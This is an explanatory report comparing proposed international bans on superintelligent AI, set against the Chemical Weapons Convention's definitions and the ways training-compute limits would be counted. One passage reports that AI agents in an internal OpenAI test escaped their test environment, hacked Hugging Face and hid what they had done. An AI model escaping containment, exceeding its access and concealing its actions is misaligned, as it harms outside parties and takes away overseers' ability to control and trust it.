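# What an International Ban on AI Could Prohibit: Training Runs, Techniques, Capabilities, Models and Uses

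## Where in the life of an AI system a ban could apply

An international ban on AI would be a treaty under which states agree not to build, keep or use some kind of artificial intelligence, and to stop people on their territory from doing so. No such treaty exists. The best-known recent proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built yet. They differ on what to forbid along the way. A ban could prohibit a large training run, a line of research, a dangerous capability, superintelligence itself, a finished model, or a purpose that a model serves. Whatever the ban names is called the object of prohibition, and an inspector or a court must be able to identify it.

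Governments have so far issued only declarations. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The only texts that contain prohibitions are drafts.

### Three drafts and their status

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic steps and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

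The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a proposed British law, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK and would require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. As of early December 2026 it is not law, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

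Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also make it US policy to seek international agreements with the same aims. The bill is not law either. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it fails to pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

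### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters fear that people could permanently lose control of a superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant, for example. They want a treaty because a country that stops alone gains little. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, describes a concrete example of the danger from the summer of 2026. During an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents got out of their test environment, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Some of the people who build these systems have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including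 a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune.

The most powerful opponent of a ban is President Donald Trump. Speaking at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he repeated an objection to any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race in which the United States leads China and whoever reaches superintelligence first wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On that view, a ban would give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues accept this but think racing is worse. They list the loss of the lead among the downsides of their own draft, along with forgone benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, and the chance that inspections leak secrets. Trump's objection therefore depends on whether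 the winner of the race could control what it had built, since winning would otherwise benefit nobody.

Many people want restrictions on AI, but not these ones. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an American advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but stopped short of endorsing their ban, according to Roll Call. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, calls for licences, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI, which then does the same). Such a halt would target capabilities rather than the size of training runs, though the same people might well vote for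 both kinds of limit.

### One model, from idea to use

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example because it went through all the stages that a more dangerous system would. It is well behind today's best models, and nobody thinks it is superintelligent.

DeepSeek's model began as a research idea. Its researchers thought that a model rewarded for solving checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, would learn to reason through them at length. A ban at this stage would apply to a technique or a line of research. The MIRI draft would have states restrict work on training methods that sharply raise general capability or sharply cut the computation needed, but not work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The British bill would outlaw automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research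 and development with little human direction. Violations would be hard to detect because ideas leave few traces. Scher and colleagues would look for banned research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, which is more intrusive than counting machines.

Next came pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two prices, so adding up a receipt with 31 items takes 30 FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Scher and colleagues put it at about 4×10^24 (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-R1.

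The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty rates it at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. One PC running at full capacity would therefore need roughly 400 to 1,300 years to train DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek did most of the training in about two months with roughly two thousand chips.

That concentration of hardware makes the training run an attractive target for a ban. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies, and inspectors can look for the chips. A law can also apply earlier, to the chips themselves. The MIRI draft would move all but small clusters into monitored buildings, and the British bill would require designated suppliers to keep a register of who gets computing capacity, how much, and, as far as the suppliers know, for what purpose.

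Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but do little else that customers would pay for. Developers then shape the model's skills and behaviour in post-training, which is where DeepSeek applied its idea about rewards. A ban could measure post-training as it would any other training run, or it could apply to the capabilities that result. A capability is something a system can do when tested well, whether or not it tends to do it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* takes the second approach. It lists "precursor skills", such as breaking into computer networks without meaningful human direction, and would require developers to take precautions against improving them. Testing for a skill requires a model, so by the time anyone can confirm that a system has a forbidden capability, somebody has already built it. Precautions during training avoid this problem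 only to the extent that developers can predict which skills the training will produce.

Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that, with a modest amount of code, make up the model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. At this stage, a ban could apply to possessing, copying or releasing the weights. ControlAI's draft would have a court confiscate the weights after a conviction and, unless it needs them as evidence, order their destruction along with any copies and backups. That might work against a company that kept its weights to itself, but DeepSeek put R1's on the internet for anyone to download, and no judge can now say where all the copies are. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also raises this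 problem, listing stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

The next stage is deployment, or putting the model to use. A developer can use a new model internally for months before any public launch, to write code or help with research. The same committee also lists controls on internal deployment as a gap. Roll Call describes the Sanders-Casar bill as requiring final approval before public deployment. An approval rule worded that way would not cover a model that is never released to the public, although the bill's other provisions might. ControlAI's text, which is not limited to public deployment, would make it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligent system anywhere in the UK.

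Operating a trained model means running it to get outputs, which is called inference. This takes little computation compared with training. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each fragment of a word that it writes, at roughly two FLOP per weight, so a page of text takes some 5×10^13 FLOP. The home PC above could do that much arithmetic in about half a second, though its memory couldn't hold the weights. A ban on inference would prohibit running a given model, so it could cover systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the use of today's models legal. In their scheme, inspectors first establish whether chips are training new models or running old ones.

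The last stage is use, when a person applies the system to a task, such as summarising a contract or writing a fraudulent invoice. A use ban prohibits a purpose or practice, regardless of which model is used. This is the most familiar kind of rule, since fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a chatbot.

Superintelligence describes what a system is, or would be if finished, rather than a stage in its life. Lawmakers who ban it therefore still have to tie the ban to acts that a court can examine. ControlAI's draft ties it to developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. It also covers reckless development, so that a prosecutor could bring a case before a superintelligence exists.

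As of December 2026 no treaty bans any of these objects, from the research technique to the use.

### What the choice of object changes

If a company repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, the run itself would be illegal under the MIRI draft because it would use about four times the permitted compute. A ban on uses would not apply to the training, since the company would not yet have used the model for anything. Customers would then use it mostly for ordinary programming and homework. Even if all of them obeyed the law, the model would still exist, and someone else could use it illegally.

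Conversely, a small model that a gang trains on a few chips to write scam messages would fall far below any proposed compute limit, but a ban on that use would cover it. Rough also notes that harm can arise during development, as with biased training data, or during use, as with cybercrime.

What a ban prohibits also determines who enforces it and when. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit by visiting a fairly small number of data centres, and they can stop a training run partway through. A ban on uses would leave police and courts to deal with a very large number of users, mostly after the violation. But a use ban can target particular purposes, while a compute limit applies equally to a run intended for medicine and a run of the same size intended for anything else. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore allow its technical body to authorise specialised training for narrow safety or medical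 purposes. Officials would then have to judge what a run is for as well as measure its compute.

In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals with both peaceful and deadly uses, as a precedent for action on superintelligent AI. The convention's negotiators could build on toxicity, a property of the chemical itself that is directly connected to the injury they wanted to prevent. A FLOP count measures how much computation went into a model, and the drafters of an AI treaty would have to establish the connection between that computation and any injury themselves.

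## What toxicity does in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It has 193 member states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. The members have destroyed all 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons that they declared, according to the Arms Control Association. The negotiators wrote a single definition that covers sarin, which has almost no peaceful use; chlorine, which has a great many; and poisons that no chemist had made yet.

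### The definition in Article II

In Article I, states undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article II defines what counts as a chemical weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, publishes the article in full.

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or how it is made. The requirement of chemical action on life processes excludes conventional weapons. An ordinary artillery shell explodes through a chemical reaction, but it kills by blast and fragments, so it is not a chemical weapon.

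Taken alone, this definition would cover an absurd range of things, including bleach, petrol and most medicines. But toxicity alone bans nothing. It marks out the field, and purpose and quantity then decide what is illegal within it. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Article II contains no list of forbidden purposes. It lists the permitted ones, and any other purpose makes the chemical a weapon:

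- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The military exception lets an air force keep hydrazine, for example, a poisonous rocket fuel that it wants for thrust.

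A rule based purely on intent would be easy to abuse, since a government caught with nerve gas could always call it research. The exception therefore applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This objective element guards against abuse of the intent element, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can measure a stockpile without having to determine its owner's intent. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of sarin, but five tonnes would fail the condition, whatever its director said about the purpose.

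Article II also covers hardware. Munitions and devices are chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" to cause death or harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and so is equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A crop sprayer could spread nerve gas, but it stays legal because it was designed to spread pesticide. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, explains that the negotiators needed this limit because the treaty was not supposed to restrict conventional weapons. In some munitions, a fairly harmless chemical sits inside the shell and soldiers insert a second one shortly before firing, so that the two form a poison on the way to the target. The negotiators closed a possible loophole by counting each component as a chemical weapon even if a state stores it separately.

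### Chlorine in a waterworks, sarin in a laboratory

Both sides used choking agents such as chlorine extensively in the First World War. Chlorine gas sinks into trenches and makes the lungs fill with fluid. Today manufacturers use chlorine in many commercial products, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water.

Suppose a waterworks supplies 100,000 people with 150 litres each per day and adds two milligrams of chlorine to every litre. It needs 30 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 11 tonnes a year. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, but the waterworks has no chemical weapons, because its purpose is peaceful and a store of a few tonnes is consistent with that purpose.

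Suppose someone steals a cylinder from the store to release the gas on a crowd. The chlorine's chemistry has not changed, but it is a chemical weapon even before anyone opens the valve, because the treaty prohibits acquiring or keeping a chemical for that purpose as well as using it. Quantity can also be evidence of a violation. If the waterworks held 500 tonnes, about 45 years' supply, its managers would struggle to explain why water treatment required so much.

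The same steps give a different result for sarin, a nerve agent. It blocks an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and it can kill within minutes. The OPCW's fact sheet puts it among the chemicals with virtually no legitimate peaceful uses. The treaty still allows states to hold it for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but not for industrial or agricultural ones.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets out strict limits. A country may have no more than one tonne of sarin and similar agents in total at any time. It must do most of its production at one small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its work internationally. That exemption can still cover many lethal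 doses, because a few milligrams of the strongest nerve agents can kill a person. National licensing partly fills this gap. In Britain, possessing any amount of such a chemical generally requires a licence, and officials first check that the type and quantity fit the stated purpose.

### The schedules as a list for inspectors

No agency could inspect every business that handles something poisonous, so the treaty has an annex with three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must report and inspectors may check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for dangerous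 chemicals that industry may well make in such quantities.

The more common a chemical's peaceful use, the larger the quantity that triggers a declaration or an inspection. The figures below are for a plant site's activity over a year. They come from the American site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* and, for chemicals on no schedule, the UK government's guidance.

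| Group | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | All production, except at laboratories making under 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, with asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
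| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Much of the ordinary chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Chlorine is not in this table because it is on no schedule and contains no carbon, which puts it outside the rule for organic chemicals. Inspectors therefore do not routinely count the cylinders at the waterworks. The ban still covers the stolen cylinder because, under the annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

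*Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002), a report on a workshop of 41 officials and experts, warned of a trend towards reading the convention too narrowly. It said that the schedules could never be comprehensive, and that it was a mistake to think the ban did not cover a chemical, such as Novichok, because the schedules did not list it.

### How Novichok agents got onto the list

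Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed because, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they feared exposing their intelligence sources and showing other countries what to make.

In March 2018, someone attacked Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. His daughter was also poisoned. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. That June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died. None of the convention's schedules covered these agents as weapons-grade poisons, but the attack was still illegal under the convention because using a toxic chemical to hurt people is not a permitted purpose.

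Adding the Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules would subject them to reporting and inspection. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of agents in October 2018, and Russia responded in November with a rival proposal of five items. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the dispute that followed. The OPCW's executive council backed the joint proposal and rejected the Russian one, largely because one of the five items did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent the matter to the annual conference of all the states parties. After Russia dropped the disputed item, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, the date given in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*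 (2019). It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began, and it came 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

The two sides also disagreed about how broadly to describe a chemical. Russia's version of the two families covered seven molecules. The joint proposal defined each family as a molecular skeleton with four positions where a chemist could attach carbon chains of various lengths. Kelle calculates the number of possible molecules from the 879 chains with up to ten carbon atoms, excluding those that form rings. Two of the positions can also hold hydrogen, so each has 880 options. The other two hold a pair of chains whose order doesn't matter, which gives 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 pairs. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives about 300 billion molecules.

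Critics objected that some of the 300 billion chemicals might not be very toxic. Including them seems to do little harm, since the OPCW's scientific advisers could find no current use for any of the families they had reviewed. Listing an equally broad family of common industrial chemicals would have caused a great deal of trouble for legitimate businesses.

A narrow entry, by contrast, can miss close relatives of the chemical it lists. One of the Russian items that the conference adopted was a single Novichok molecule, and in April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that states or terrorists could make close relatives of it that Schedule 1 did not cover. That August, two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several chemicals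 that states had just added. Although the list was already out of date, Article II covered the new agent without any amendment.

### Tear gas, sedatives and weedkillers

Riot control agents such as tear gas caused long and heated arguments during the negotiations, according to the OPCW's fact sheet. The compromise defines them separately, as unscheduled chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. States must declare which ones they hold and may use them for law enforcement, but not as a method of warfare. Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not fire the same gas into an enemy trench, even though it is equally toxic in both places. Article II doesn't define law enforcement, so it is less clear whether a soldier may use tear gas against a riot in occupied territory.

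Sedatives and anaesthetics strained the law enforcement exception further. Some governments saw these drugs, which act on the central nervous system, as a way to knock people out without killing them. Participants at Pearson's workshop in September 2002 already worried that work on "non-lethal weapons" could seriously erode the treaty. A month later, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type drug into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages. Well over a hundred hostages died, most of them from the drug. A dose that puts one person to sleep can stop another's breathing, and nobody can control how much each person inhales in a crowded hall.

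The treaty does not mention such drugs by name. The OPCW's web page *What is a Chemical Weapon?* treats them as covered by the general purpose criterion insofar as they are toxic chemicals. That left open whether police could lawfully use them. In December 2021 the states parties decided, by a vote rather than by consensus, that releasing them as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

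Both disputes were about which purposes to permit, not what toxicity means, and states settled them, as far as they did, by political decision. The definition of toxicity does matter for herbicides. It covers harm to people and animals, so a chemical that only kills plants falls outside it, and the preamble only recognises that other agreements prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare. The general purpose criterion does apply, however, if an army deliberately uses a herbicide to poison people.

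A good definition also cannot ensure that governments comply with a ban. Costanzi and Koblentz accuse both Syria and Russia of using chemical weapons while they were members of the convention. Better wording in Article II is very unlikely to have stopped either government.

### Six tests for a ban

The convention's definition works by combining toxicity, purpose, quantity and an adjustable list. From what it achieves, a drafter can draw six tests to apply to any proposed ban, including one on AI, whether or not AI has a property like toxicity.

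The first is breadth. A ban is broad enough if it covers dangerous things that nobody had invented or disclosed when its drafters finished. Novichok agents were illegal as weapons for 23 years before they were added to Schedule 1, because the negotiators had defined chemical weapons by their toxic effect rather than by a list of known poisons.

Toxicity is also how a chemical weapon injures people, so a chemist who removed it to escape the ban would be left with a useless weapon. A ban on green gases would be much less closely linked to harm, because a chemist could change the colour and keep the poison. The link is strong enough if nobody can remove the banned property and still keep the danger.

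Something a treaty prohibits is measurable if inspectors from a rival country can establish from physical evidence or records whether it is present. After the Salisbury attack, an OPCW team collected its own samples, and several laboratories independently identified the same chemical that Britain had reported, without needing to trust the British government or know who the attacker was. The purpose a chemical is meant for is harder to establish, which is why the condition on types and quantities matters so much.

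The convention's biggest improvement on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 was to apply earlier. The protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but let states develop and stockpile them. Under the convention, a state that plans a new small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals must declare it at least 180 days before work begins. States must also declare, before each year starts, the plants that are expected to handle Schedule 2 chemicals above the thresholds that year. These rules apply early enough if inspectors can find and stop a violation before it harms anyone.

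The convention's permitted purposes and thresholds leave room for ordinary work such as making medicines and cleaning water. States have also added exceptions where the rules got in the way. For instance, laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, to test for shellfish poisoning. Countries normally have to give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, they can notify the OPCW at the time of transfer. A ban leaves enough room for harmless work if the people doing it face only modest paperwork and checks.

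The last test is ease of updating. A ban passes if its members can change the technical details without renegotiating the treaty, and can do so before the technology makes the old details useless. Changing the convention's articles requires a special conference at which no state votes against the change, followed by ratification. The schedules can be changed by a quicker procedure, which states used to add Novichok agents, but even that took more than a year from the first proposal to adoption. The delay was tolerable because the general purpose criterion already covered the agents. If the schedules had been the whole ban, Novichok weapons would have been legal during that time.

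## Setting a limit on training compute

A treaty that caps training compute needs a way of counting it that rival governments will accept. The two common methods calculate compute from the model and its training data or from the chips used.

### Counting from the model and from the chips

The first method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. Tokens are the fragments of words into which developers split text before training. The 6 is approximately the number of FLOP per weight needed to train on each token. Running the token through the model, as in inference, takes about two, and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

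DeepSeek made R1 by further training its V3 model, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Like R1, V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 3×10^24 for V3 and a higher figure for R1 that includes the further training. Counting all 671 billion weights would give 6×10^25, about 18 times too much, so a treaty should specify which weights count.

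The second method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend a lot of time waiting for data. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed they would have performed 9.6×10^24 FLOP. Engineers usually get 30% to 50% of the peak in a large run, which gives a range of 2.9×10^24 to 4.8×10^24 FLOP. The estimate from the model falls within that range.

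The chip-based estimate is rougher but harder to fake. A developer can lie about how many tokens it used, but inspectors who know which chips are in the building and how long they ran can calculate the maximum compute the developer could have used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that current compute rules in three jurisdictions all rely on figures from the companies, with no independent technical way to verify them.

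### What the wording has to settle

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If a treaty doesn't name a format, parties could therefore dispute how much compute it allows by a factor of two or four. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations would count in full, and the same number of 32-bit operations would count roughly double, so a developer could not shrink the total by switching formats. The definition in an earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023),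 is weaker because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the shorter formats, which developers now use for most training.

Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, causes a bigger problem. Suppose a company spends 5×10^23 FLOP training a small model to imitate R1, a technique called distillation. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so on its wording only those 5×10^23 FLOP count. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), would add the training of R1 itself, which brings the total to at least 4.5×10^24. If the limit were 10^24, the small model would be legal under the MIRI draft but illegal under Aguirre's rule. Aguirre counts every earlier computation that could have changed the result, stopping only where a human made a significant change to the input. That closes the loophole,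 but an inspector would need to know the history of every model whose writing ended up in the training data, and the internet is now full of such writing.

The two texts also differ on discarded runs. Aguirre leaves out trial models that developers examined and discarded. The MIRI definition covers large-scale searches for good training settings if they update a model's parameters. If a developer trains ten versions at 2×10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best, Aguirre's total is 2×10^23 FLOP. Inspectors applying the MIRI text could treat all ten as one search and get 2×10^24.

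Aguirre adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, to the model's original total. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit for fine-tuning. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so Aguirre's method would have made even small adjustments to them illegal.

### The MIRI draft's thresholds

Under the MIRI draft, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must report the run before it starts, estimate its FLOP, and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the partly trained model shows worrying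 abilities.

The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the treaty, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP of post-training, about a fortieth of the compute DeepSeek used for R1. The articles on definitions and training don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. A developer could finish one run of 9×10^22 FLOP and apply for another, although the inspectors could refuse.

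To make these limits enforceable, the draft would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Chips in the same place count as one cluster, so owners could not avoid the rule by spreading them around a building. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if a fast enough link connects them or they work on the same job.

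Scher and colleagues chose 16 by asking how much training a cluster just under the limit could do. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at about 2×10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and 50% utilisation:

16 × 2×10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes a little over a week. The banned level of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The drafters conclude that someone with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold but would find an illegal training run impractical.

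By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 operations in only 73 days, so a small group could break that ban from an office. The chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes would hold R1, although conventional training of all its weights would need several times as much.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and inspectors who heard about the run the next morning would be too late to stop it. The draft therefore has to require approval in advance.

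### Limits a thousand times apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals, including the compute "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). The table below adds Miotti's 2023 treaty to this comparison. Its last column shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to reach each ban's threshold, on MIRI's assumptions about speed.

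| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | 3 hours |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 | 28 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 4 months |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 4 months |

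The 10^25 entry is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The figures differ so much mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues think that a limit set too high could be catastrophic, so they put theirs slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They wanted a buffer because better methods would make later models of the same size more capable. They also cite a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. AI companies would lose less, since they could keep running their old models.

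Aguirre instead chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than anyone had yet used to train a model. He intends the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on licensing and strict legal liability to deal with less extreme systems. He concedes that a compute limit probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe social disruption unless the limit is quite low. His cap is somewhat stricter than it looks because he counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

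The ban Miotti proposed in 2023 began at 10^24, and the plan he wrote with colleagues two years later began at 10^27.

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, each took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, with gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. Repeating any of those runs would be illegal under the two strictest drafts and legal under the rest. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. That total includes post-training, as backslashN noted. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

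A ban at 10^27 would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, unless Aguirre's rule on synthetic data had raised their compute totals at least tenfold. backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for any agreement that relies on checking compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute it takes to reach the more dangerous capabilities, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26.

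### Why the drafters chose compute

A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a word such as "dangerous". Arms control has used numerical limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, once it has decided on the number of parameters and tokens.

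Al Ramiah and colleagues considered using tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger but decided against it. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and an advanced system might fail in some other way. A compute limit stops the run regardless of what the model would have done. Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use broad capability tests to decide when to lower the limit.

A limit on training compute is also attractive because large training runs need chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits. A treaty agency could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

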